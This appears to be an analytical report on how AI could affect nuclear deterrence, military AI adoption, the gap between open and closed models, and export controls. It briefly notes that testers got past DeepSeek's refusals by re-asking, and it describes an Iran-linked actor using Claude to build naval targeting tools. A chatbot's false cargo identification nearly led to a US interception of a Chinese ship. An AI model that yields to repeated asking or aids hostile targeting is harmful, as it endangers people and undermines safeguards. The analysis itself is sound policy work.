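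Better sensors can also protect submarines. Russia and China keep their submarines mostly in waters close to home, where aircraft, mines and fixed sensors can threaten any submarine hunting them. Stefanick expects new technology to work in these waters before it works in distant oceans, and thinks missile submarines will probably remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, calls China's ongoing buildup arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea military power since the Cold War.

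Submarines have been vulnerable before, however. Winter-Levy points out that the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines at times from the 1960s to the 1980s. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy thinks that even then the United States could not have carried out a splendid first strike.

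### OpenAI's example: undersea research ten times faster

Forecasts of what sensors can do in 20 years usually assume that research continues at about its normal pace. Pruet and colleagues drop that assumption in their thought experiment about undersea sensing. If AI made scientific progress ten times faster by 2030, then by 2040 science would be about fifty years ahead of where navies would normally expect it to be when the last Columbia-class submarine retires.

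Pruet and colleagues base the example on real research. A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and superconducting sensors are exceptionally sensitive to such distortions. Researchers have begun using generative AI to look for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, which would make these sensors easier to deploy in large numbers. Nobody had confirmed a breakthrough when Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026.

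Even a very sensitive magnetic sensor would have a limited range. The magnetic field of a small object weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive could detect a submarine only ten times as far away. Natural magnetic noise might reduce that gain. A navy would still need an enormous number of sensors to search an ocean.

Deploying new systems also takes time. Suppose a 20-year programme consists of ten years of research followed by ten years of building, sea trials and installation. If AI makes only the research ten times faster, the programme still takes 11 years, and even instant research would only cut it to ten. A tenfold gain in research speed can therefore mean less than a twofold gain in the speed of fielding. This doesn't contradict Pruet and colleagues, who are describing the state of the science. However, an attacker that finished nine years early might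 still catch its rival unprepared.

It is also unclear whether AI will speed up science that much. Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. They also quote the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science by getting good predictions from incorrect theories, which would let researchers keep using those theories for longer.

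### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. Crews hide them in tunnels, under bridges and beneath netting, and move them between hiding places. AI is better suited to finding these trucks than submarines. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, and China has paraded its launchers through Beijing, so there are pictures to train AI on. Winter-Levy thinks AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search and bomb. Specialised image-recognition software could do much of this work, with general models helping to combine its results with other intelligence.

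The attacker's weapons must then arrive before the truck has gone far. At 60 kilometres an hour, it could be up to ten kilometres away after ten minutes, somewhere within an area of about 314 square kilometres. After two minutes, the area is only about 13 square kilometres. Trucks mostly have to follow roads, which makes both areas smaller.

In RAND's model of this problem, the number of warheads needed depends heavily on flight time. Geist and Lohn report that, with a flight time of ten minutes, destroying one launcher with high confidence would take three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton warheads. An attack on 100 launchers would therefore use 300 of the larger warheads. Accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby would need only one or two warheads per launcher, and even conventional weapons might work from a few minutes away.

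Moving weapons so close would alarm the rival, perhaps enough to make it fire its own missiles before losing them. Geist and Lohn suggest verifiable agreements to keep such weapons at a distance. An attacker could also use missiles that change course in flight, but these would need extremely sophisticated guidance to reduce the number of warheads by much.

Pimpale proposes finding launchers with the same radar satellites, which can see at night and through cloud, the conditions in which crews have traditionally moved them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that defenders have cheap countermeasures. Defenders can cover roads with netting, build decoys, drive faster or, in a war, attack the satellites. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. Nine convincing decoys for every real launcher would force an attacker to strike ten targets instead of one, and better AI would help only if some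 sensor could detect a difference between the decoys and the launcher.

### Disabling command systems

General models could contribute most directly to attacks on command systems, because they are already good at finding software flaws. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised Zero Energy, a simulated company network, in every completed run. But a nuclear command system is much harder to disable. According to Lalwani, the American one has more than 150 separate systems, including warning satellites, radars and mobile command centres. Some countries also have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, which attackers would gain little by locating with AI because they are deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

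Winter-Levy also argues that, while the UK's AI Security Institute can attack its own networks as often as it likes, an attacker can't rehearse on a rival's nuclear network without risking that the rival will mistake the test for the start of a nuclear strike. The attacker would have to practise on a model built from incomplete information about a secret system. Keeping access to the real network until the day of the attack would also risk discovery.

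Retaliation might follow even if the attack succeeded. British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order a nuclear response. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, by most accounts, would transfer launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond.

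An attacker might aim only to delay the response. Winter-Levy thinks a cyber attack might give an attacker time to hit submarines and launchers, and considers this the most uncertain part of the question. Pimpale also doubts that an attacker could hack a rival's launch-on-warning system outright, but thinks AI might find ways to confuse it or slow it down. A delay of even a few minutes could matter, because submarine-launched missiles on a low trajectory could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes.

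### Missile defence and the cost of hardware

Most land-based missiles would take just under half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, a defence must detect the launch, track perhaps hundreds of missiles, distinguish warheads from decoys, and hit the warheads. AI could help with all of these except the last, which depends on having enough interceptors in the right places. To recognise decoys, AI would need data that rivals have strong reasons to hide or falsify. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

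Pimpale argues that AI could make missile defenses affordable by the mid-2030s. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so one side can always add missiles more cheaply than the other can stop them. The defender would have the advantage if the interceptor cost $100,000, but that requires a hundredfold fall in price, and Pimpale predicts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by about tenfold. A tenfold fall would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and the other side could still add cheap decoys. A much richer defender might accept that expense, especially if it had already destroyed most of the missiles in a first strike.

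The tenfold figure also looks high on the evidence Pimpale gives. At two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research, development and administration account for about half to 70% of spending. If AI cut all of those costs tenfold and other costs stayed the same, total costs would fall only by a factor of about 1.8 to 2.6. Pimpale argues that much of the remaining spending also goes to desk work, such as manufacturing engineering and quality control, and that purchased parts are expensive partly because of their own development costs. For example, a device that satellites use to determine their orientation can cost over $100,000, although its materials may cost only a few thousand. These savings could be large, but a tenfold cut in total cost would also require production and materials to become much cheaper.

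Even a perfect missile defence would not stop every nuclear weapon. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, and a state could smuggle a small nuclear device into an enemy port.

### Why near-perfect tracking may not be enough

A splendid first strike has to succeed against every kind of nuclear force at almost the same moment. Even one part of it can easily fail. Suppose an attacker must destroy ten missile submarines and has an independent 0.9 probability of destroying each one. The probability of destroying all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. On average, one submarine survives, possibly with 200 warheads. Even if the probability for each is 0.99, there is still about a 10% chance that at least one survives.

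In practice, the outcomes might be correlated, which would make both complete success and complete failure more likely. Suppose the attacker relies on a new sensor that has a 90% chance of working against every submarine and a 10% chance of working against none. Each submarine's chance of destruction is still 90%, but the chance of destroying all ten rises from 35% to 90%, and the chance that all ten survive rises from one in ten billion to one in ten.

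Submarines of the same design might share a magnetic or acoustic signature, which would produce this kind of correlation. A decoy technique that fooled the sensor would also affect every attack that relied on that sensor. The attacker would need great confidence in a method it could never test against the whole fleet at once.

Lalwani asks whether a US president would stake the country's survival on an AI system's assessment that it had located all of China's nuclear weapons. Leaders may also decide against a first strike for other reasons. The United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders doubted that the public would accept an attack.

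US policy has long favoured damage limitation, which means targeting a rival's nuclear forces to reduce the harm they could do. Planners who take this view see a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20, so even an imperfect attack can seem worthwhile to them. Many academics argue instead that destroying 90% of a large arsenal achieves little, since the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. If leaders accept the case for damage limitation, AI could affect their decisions well before it could find every submarine.

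### Could AI progress outrun the countermeasures?

The case for lasting deterrence also relies on defenders having time to adapt. *superintelligence vs the second strike*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that new weapons have so far arrived slowly enough to give them that time. According to the essay, if the United States had acquired a modern intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, before the Soviet Union had nuclear submarines, it would have been tempted to strike before the Soviet Union could diversify its forces. The essay warns that self-improving AI could create a similar gap.

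Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast AI progress could change their conclusion. They think this depends on whether that progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can respond. They still expect some delay, because armed forces would have to test new systems, change their plans and persuade political leaders to act. Some physical problems would also remain hard. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, report a more radical suggestion by the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner that superintelligent AI could locate nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with tiny drones. Those drones would still have to be built and put in place before an attack.

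The type of breakthrough could matter as much as its speed. A rival would probably notice thousands of new satellites or sensors across the ocean, but might not notice better software for analysing data the attacker already collects. Winter-Levy therefore thinks software could open a larger window of vulnerability. Software would also be the part of the system most likely to improve directly with larger general models.

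### Horowitz's account of confidence and mistrust

Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the danger depends partly on how secure states already feel. A state that is confident its nuclear forces would survive an attack has little reason to automate its early-warning system or put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles, but a state that fears losing its forces may accept the risks of doing so. This could explain why Russia has shown more interest than the United States in nuclear-armed uncrewed vehicles. North Korea and Pakistan might also be more tempted by automation.

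The danger also depends on whether people trust AI more or less than its performance warrants. In Horowitz's cycle, hype comes first, then a trust gap, until experience aligns expectations with what the technology can do. The risk to strategic stability is greatest when people are overconfident in AI, because operators may let a machine make judgements that they should make themselves.

Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events when the aid failed to flag them, and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. By contrast, when a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles in 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that it had malfunctioned.

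Distrust can also be dangerous if officials ignore a good system that would have exposed a false alarm. Some distrust may still help protect against overconfidence.

On this account, risk may rise and then fall as AI improves. Armed forces will not field a system that clearly does not work, and mature systems should cause fewer accidents. Horowitz sees the greatest danger in between, when enthusiasm leads armed forces to deploy AI that still has serious flaws. RAND's workshop participants similarly thought the riskiest time would be right after AI made a new capability possible. Faster progress might therefore reduce the risk of accidents by shortening this period, while very slow progress might keep armed forces from deploying the systems at all.

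Horowitz presents the cycle as a conceptual model, and there is little evidence yet on how armed forces will use AI in nuclear systems. Some technologies never go through a period of hype, and accidents can set back the adoption of others. Learning from experience is also especially hard in nuclear early warning, because there has never been a nuclear exchange and operators have only simulations, exercises and false alarms to learn from.

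A rival may also overestimate AI, and its reaction can cause harm even if the technology does not work. Geist and Lohn describe how Russia, worried about the survival of its mobile launchers, reinvested in large missiles in fixed silos. Its leaders would have to launch many of these before incoming warheads arrived, leaving them less time to recognise a false alarm. Winter-Levy writes that delegating launch authority or driving launchers faster could protect a country's forces but make accidents more likely.

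People can correct mistaken beliefs about AI as they gain experience with it, but that experience would not reassure them if submarines really had become easy to find. Horowitz accepts that some uses of AI, if developed as far as strategists imagine, would probably undermine parts of some countries' second-strike capability, and that slower progress would be safer in those cases. As AI matures, the risk from misplaced trust could therefore fall while the risk from accurate tracking rises.

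## How quickly new models reach armed forces and rivals

Misplaced trust in AI becomes dangerous only when armed forces use the AI, and a system that could track submarines becomes a threat only when a navy deploys it. A new model's strategic effects therefore depend on its release date and on two delays. The fielding lag is the time until armed forces use the model, and the leader-follower gap is the time until another country or group has one as good. The US government has been trying to shorten its own fielding lag and, less consistently, to keep China behind.

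### The 30-day target

On 9 January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior officials and commanders an AI strategy for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026). He wanted the latest models "deployed within 30 days of public release", and the ability to meet that deadline was to be a primary criterion for buying models.

Hegseth also targeted the rules that normally make such a pace impossible. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by statute. An office that refuses the department's AI chief access to data has seven days to justify the refusal. Contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use". Seven lead projects had six months to produce a first demonstration. One builds AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes, and another aims to turn technical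 intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

Hegseth expects military AI to remain a race for the foreseeable future, and told officials that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". In June, President Trump signed a memorandum applying a similar policy across the national security agencies. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the memorandum orders the rapid adoption of the most advanced models from several suppliers. The fact sheet also mentions agreements in May with eight AI companies to put their products on classified networks.

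### GenAI.mil and the removal of Claude

The best-documented case of adoption is GenAI.mil, a portal that gives about three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models for unclassified work. It opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported over a million users after two months, and the department later counted 1.6 million in the first six months.

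Adding more suppliers took much longer. Work on a version of ChatGPT for sensitive unclassified information began in February 2026, and in June an OpenAI official expected to deploy it in early July. It went live on 31 August, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Other parts of the government had been using ChatGPT since at least January 2025, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform*. xAI's Grok joined the portal the same day as ChatGPT, about eight months after the Pentagon signed an agreement for it.

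A former defence official who took part in such preparations described them to Nextgov as "arduous". Staff have to find computing capacity, keep track of users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask of it. The Pentagon's information systems agency builds the computing environment, while the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could enter or the model could get out.

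Claude was also due to join the portal, but Anthropic wanted contracts that barred the Pentagon from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded freedom to use the model for any lawful purpose, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk around the end of February and ordered staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. In August, a federal judge called the government's actions "illegal and baseless", but a separate case was still before an appeals court in September.

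The removal is a rare measure of how long it takes to replace a model that armed forces already rely on. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The targeting and intelligence system Maven had switched months earlier. Michael also thought it had been a mistake to depend on a single model when the leading company can change every month. If the Pentagon keeps several suppliers connected, it should be able to adopt the next leading model faster than it adopted ChatGPT.

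Staff with access to a model can still be far from getting full use out of it. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil, the official could not build agents, connect the model to other software or use it inside an email inbox. The Department of War, however, reported that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the portal in its first six months. The department may be counting much simpler tools than the official had in mind, or features may differ between users. Either way, the number of users is a poor measure of how much military work has changed.

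### Language models in the Iran war

Armed forces were already using language models for more than paperwork. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that Trump launched a major air attack on Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools, hours after announcing that the government would stop using them. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was among the commands using Claude. Desmarais (2026), in *AI on the battlefield*, mentions media reports that the military also used it in an operation against Venezuela's leadership. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, says faster AI-assisted intelligence has allowed special forces to carry out missions that they could not have carried out years ago (Defense One, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of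 large conflict*, 2026).

The war was also reportedly the first in which the US military used AI to select targets on a large scale. In late February, an American missile hit an Iranian school and killed an estimated 120 children. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the main failures investigators found were a missed note from an intelligence analyst and military computer systems that did not exchange data. A more capable model would not have helped if the note never reached it.

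These cases give the following lags:

| Change | Start | Finish | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT joins GenAI.mil | Work begins, February 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Grok joins GenAI.mil | Agreement, about December 2025 | 31 August 2026 | about 8 months |
| Other models replace Claude on classified systems | Order, about the end of February 2026 | About 90% done by 10 September 2026 | over 6 months |
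| Pentagon opens a portal for all staff | Chatbots reach the public, late 2022 | 9 December 2025 | about 3 years |
| US military uses AI to select targets on a large scale | Project Maven begins, April 2017 | Late February 2026 | nearly 9 years |

Each row starts from a different kind of event, so averaging them would mean little. The rows also don't show whether the Pentagon is meeting its 30-day target, which runs from a model's public release. Updating ChatGPT once it is on the portal should be quicker than installing it there. But connecting a company for the first time can easily take more than half a year, even when the defence secretary has ordered everyone to move quickly.

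### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The claim was false and had come from an AI chatbot, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

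*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot about intelligence relating to a Chinese ship's manifest, or cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went out to the rest of the military.

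Commanders began preparing an interception, in an episode that one of CNN's sources said "almost started a war". Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials checked the intelligence more closely, found the error and called off the operation.

CNN relied on four unnamed people familiar with the episode, and neither the Pentagon nor the special operations headquarters for the Pacific responded to its questions. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. It is hard to judge how close the two countries came to fighting, because China might have only protested a boarding and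 the military's checks worked, though very late.

The analyst's second use of AI may have mattered as much as the original mistake, because the standard format made a chatbot's answer look like the work of trained analysts. People also tend to check chatbots' answers less than they should. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which users relied on a model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst, which is partly fair, since the analyst could have checked the manifest before writing the report.

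The crisis required only an unreliable model, an analyst with access to it and a system that passed the result along without checking it. This matters for the timing of AI risks because the danger did not depend on a stronger model, which might well have identified the cargo correctly. CNN found that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

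Better models may not reduce the number of such incidents either. If analysts write ten times as many reports with AI while the error rate halves, they will produce five times as many false reports. The risk falls only if accuracy and checking improve faster than use grows. This fits Horowitz's view that the danger peaks while AI is still maturing. A policy of fielding every new model within a month could therefore bring some dangers forward even if AI progress slowed.

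Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports that officials at Special Operations Command described AI as a way to give troops more time to focus, while a Pentagon official emphasised finding and striking targets faster.

### Evidence from China and Iran

There is much less comparable evidence from China. The Belfer Center study that described Chinese researchers using DeepSeek to generate military simulations also describes the policy behind such work. In 2020, the Chinese leadership affirmed "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and other advanced technologies, as part of its plan to modernise the armed forces by 2035. The study adds that Chinese law compels companies to cooperate with state security organs when asked. A dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon would therefore be less likely to delay adoption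 in China.

During the Iran war, several Chinese companies used AI to analyse US troop and equipment movements and published the results on social media and for commercial purposes, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict* (2026). The United States responded by asking for a halt to the distribution of satellite images. This does not establish when, or how widely, the Chinese armed forces used language models in operations. The lack of a Chinese equivalent of the ship story is weak evidence of whether China is slower or more careful, because China has less reason than an American newspaper to reveal its military mistakes.

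Iran provides the clearest case of a state-linked group using a leading American model against American forces. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an Iran-linked actor who was using Claude to build targeting material on the US Navy. According to Schuler, Claude helped write software that identified and tracked naval positions from public information. The actor collected the transponder codes of ships and aircraft, queries for commercial satellite images, details of US personnel and a list of websites that expose naval movements.

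The same actor had Claude research weaknesses in ships' satellite terminals, communications equipment and industrial control systems. This is preparation for a cyber attack, and Schuler does not mention a successful break-in. The case shows how short the fielding lag can be for an attacker who uses a commercial product. The Pentagon spent more than six months preparing ChatGPT for unclassified office work, whereas a hostile user needs only an account that the developer fails to block. The developer can still close the account later, as Anthropic did.

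### Drones and submarines

An armed force can put new software on existing computers in weeks if its rules allow. New equipment takes longer, and the delay varies by type. Gupta and Reddie (2026) point out in *The LLM Mirage* that Ukraine's armed forces run small AI models on drones at scale. These models have only millions of parameters, about a thousandth as many as the smallest language models. They run on an Nvidia computer with roughly one-fourteenth the power of the company's H200 data-centre chip. Cheap drones and modest computers can reach the front during a war, and when they arrive depends on almost nothing about the size of the latest training run.

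Submarine fleets, which take decades to plan and build, are at the other extreme. Pruet and colleagues consider what would happen if models needed only as much computing as will be available next year to make discoveries that threaten present defences. Disruption could then begin decades before current weapons programmes are complete. Slow manufacturing would also restrain the attacker, because a rival would need years to build and install new sensors. But the defender has the harder problem if it has already committed to a design it must use for decades.

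Armed forces can reduce this difference by building equipment with software that is easy to update. Hegseth's strategy requires programme managers to use modular designs so that they can replace components as quickly as commercial companies do. A drone that takes years to develop could receive a better recognition model within weeks, if its onboard computer could run it. Software updates cannot give the drone a longer range or a more sensitive radar, so the benefit of each new model would still depend on hardware that engineers chose years earlier.

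### Does adoption matter more than technology?

Many of the national security leaders whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed thought so. Richard Danzig, the former navy secretary, compared an armed force that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast with a jaw wired shut. Another interviewee thought that leaders have plenty of information about AI but lack a "visceral" belief in it, which they would get only by using it. Pruet and colleagues also note that factories at first just replaced their central source of mechanical power with electric motors. By analogy, organisations may have to redesign their work before AI makes much difference.

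The experience of the official who reported working twelve times faster at home suggests that giving staff the tools private customers already have would achieve more than waiting for the next model. One person's impression is weak evidence for the size of the gain, but there is clearly a gap between what models can do and what staff can do with them on government systems. If this gap is typical, training compute could grow rapidly for years without an equally rapid change in military power.

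The opposing argument is that capable agents can do part of the adoption work themselves. Much of the delay comes from connecting databases, writing software and fitting a product to a particular task, and models are getting better at all three. Claude helped the Iran-linked actor write an intelligence system, so the actor did not need a contractor to build it. Pruet and colleagues observe that general models are taking over functions that once needed specialised ones. An armed force that has installed one general model may not need a separate project for each new use.

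Agents cannot approve their own use, however. They need access to files, networks and other programs to be useful, which gives security agencies more to examine. A more capable agent might also do more damage if an attacker took control of it, so better models could slow approval even as they speed up installation. The Barrier Removal Board can waive many requirements, but testers would then have less time to find faults.

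Capable agents will therefore probably shorten the lag most for those with the fewest rules, such as criminal groups, covert units and states already fighting for survival. A careful armed force would still spend months testing them. This pressures the careful side to relax its standards, even if its models are better.

### How far open-weight models trail

A country that cannot train a leading model may still be able to download one that is nearly as good. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has compared the cyber attack abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that the best recent open models match closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

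The institute tested models on 70 tasks, each for a particular skill, with five attempts per task. It also tested them on The Last Ones, its simulated company network. For each open model, it looked for a closed model with similar results and compared their release dates.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
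| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

The open models did relatively worse on the long attack. AISI treats that result as weaker evidence because it has fewer test networks than separate tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked cyber skill or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

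The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards were little obstacle, as DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task but the testers got round this by asking again. Unlike Anthropic in the Iranian case, a developer that has published a model's parameters cannot cut off a hostile user.

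If the gap of four to seven months held, open models would match Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) between August and November 2026, and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) between January and April 2027. AISI warns against this kind of prediction. Its estimate reflects progress up to February 2026, before the unusually large jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which open developers may take longer to reproduce.

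A gap in months can also shrink while the difference in ability grows. With cyber time horizons doubling every 4.7 months, a model that is four to seven months ahead can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. If the doubling time halved, the same lead in months would mean tasks 3.2 to 7.9 times as long. The gap in months matters to defenders because they need time to fix their systems before an attack skill becomes widely available. A government comparing its own AI with a rival's may care more about the difference in ability.

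Attackers may not need a data centre. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a model small enough to run on a single high-end gaming processor could match the best models from about six to twelve months earlier. An attacker running many agents at once would need much more hardware.

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both come from Chinese companies, so AISI's result also gives a rough estimate of the gap between the United States and China in this one skill. The true gap could be smaller, because Chinese developers may have better models that they have not published, or larger, because American companies use new models internally before releasing them. AISI cautions that its results do not apply to other capabilities.

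### Chips and export controls

The United States has tried to widen its lead over China mainly by restricting the chips China can buy. Gupta and Reddie trace the policy to the scholar Ben Buchanan's argument that computing power is a uniquely durable American advantage. Data and algorithms spread easily, but advanced chips are physical goods made in few places, so governments can license and inspect their sale.

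US policy has changed repeatedly. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. In January 2025, it announced a much broader system that also covered the parameters of trained models and set limits on computing power for many other countries. Within four months, the new administration said it would rescind that system. In December 2025, it approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to selected Chinese customers, with the US government taking a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie blame these reversals on the lack of an agreed definition of the military harm the controls should prevent, which left the decision open to commercial bargaining.

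They also doubt that the controls block the most immediate threats. Chinese companies trained strong language models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, on chips that complied with the rules. Someone in China also created Zhousidun, a set of images for training a model to find the radars and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Like the software on Ukraine's drones, such a model needs far less computing power than a leading language model.

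This criticism is convincing for drones and image recognition, but less so for the dangers that depend on general models, such as faster military research or large teams of cyber agents. For those, a shortage of chips can buy time. Suppose a follower has 1/k of the leader's training compute, and its effective compute grows by a factor of G each year. It will reach the leader's present level in

ln k / ln G years.

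With a tenfold shortfall and algorithms that improve threefold a year, the delay depends on how fast the follower can add computing power:

| Yearly growth in the follower's training compute | Delay |
|---|---|
| 5× | 10 months |
| 2.5× | 14 months |
| None | 25 months |

Like limits on R&D compute, controls delay the follower most when they keep slowing its growth instead of cutting its supply once. Selling chips shortens the delay. If H200 sales halved the shortfall, the follower would arrive about three months sooner in the fastest case and almost eight months sooner in the slowest. These figures are illustrative, because the size of China's shortfall is uncertain and a follower can also save computing by copying methods the leader has already tested.

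Chips matter after training too, since a country with more of them can run more copies of a model. Pruet and colleagues propose tracking this as "National Inference Compute", the rate at which a country can produce model output of a given quality. They would also measure how long a government needs to bring private computing power into national use after deciding to do so. In a short crisis, a country with more chips might gain little from them if its rival could put its own to military use in days. China's legal powers over its companies might therefore make up for some of its chip shortage.

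### Why better algorithms help followers and leaders

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for any given skill, and export controls do not stop algorithms from improving. Suppose that a model needs 10^27 FLOP of training compute to plan a certain kind of attack, and a follower has enough chips for only 10^26. If algorithms improve threefold a year and the follower can use them, the requirement will fall to 10^26 in about 2.1 years, and the follower will reach that skill without buying more chips.

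The leader can use the same algorithms on ten times the computing power. By the time the follower matches the leader's earlier capability, the leader's 10^27 FLOP will be equivalent to 10^28 by the original standard. Better algorithms will have widened access to that earlier capability, but the leader will still have ten times the follower's effective compute.

Some algorithms help the leader more than its rivals. In the transformer experiment that Epoch AI described, the efficiency gain was about four times as large at the bigger of two compute budgets, which were thirtyfold apart. If two developers with those budgets both switched to the transformer, the larger one's advantage in effective compute would grow from thirtyfold to about 124-fold. An algorithm that the leader kept secret would help it even more, at least until others discovered it or somebody leaked it.

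Whether access to models or the leader's advantage matters more depends on the danger. An old control system that nobody updates becomes vulnerable once enough attackers have a sufficiently capable model, even if far better models exist elsewhere. A well-funded defender who keeps using the newest models to find and fix flaws could stay ahead of the same attackers as long as its models remain better than theirs.

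## Theories of arms racing and preventive attack, and how states have behaved

A country that trails in AI can try to catch up, negotiate limits or attack while it still has the strength. Theories of war predict that its choice depends heavily on how fast the leader's advantage is growing. Chip controls and secret algorithms widen that advantage, but they also give the trailing country less reason to wait.

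### Why the speed of a power shift matters

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is nearly always a deal that both would prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 points, one of them has a 70% chance of winning a war over it, and the war would destroy 10% of its value. The stronger state can expect 63 points from fighting and the weaker one 27. Any deal that gives the stronger state between 63 and 73 points leaves both better off.

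Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gave two main reasons why rational states might fight. Each state may have private information about its strength and a motive to misrepresent it. Or both may know everything relevant and still be unable to trust each other to keep a deal.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) explains how a shift in power creates this lack of trust. A rising state can promise to share what it will later control, but once it is stronger it will want a better deal, and no higher authority can hold it to its word. The declining state foresees this and attacks if it can get more by fighting now than from any promise its rival will later want to keep.

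Suppose the amount a rising state could get by war grows by 4 points a year for ten years, and a war would destroy 10 points. Because each year's growth is smaller than the loss from war, the two states can settle for a year and then adjust the deal, and both do better than by fighting. If all 40 points shift within one year, the most the declining state can count on afterwards is 30 points less than it could get by fighting today. The declining state then attacks unless the rising state can hand over enough in the meantime.

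Powell's condition for a breakdown amounts to this:

rising state's war payoff next year, discounted − its war payoff today > what war would destroy

Comparing one year with the next is a simplification, because leaders can look further ahead. If the rising state's payoff from war grows steadily from 20 to 60 points over ten years, and leaders value each year 10% less than the one before, its best future chance to fight is worth about 24 points today. That is only 4 points more than fighting now, so the slow shift can stay peaceful. If leaders discount by 5% a year instead, the chance to fight in ten years is worth 36 points today. That is 16 points more than fighting now, so even the slow shift could lead to war. The speed of a shift therefore matters more than its size mainly for governments that care most about the near future.

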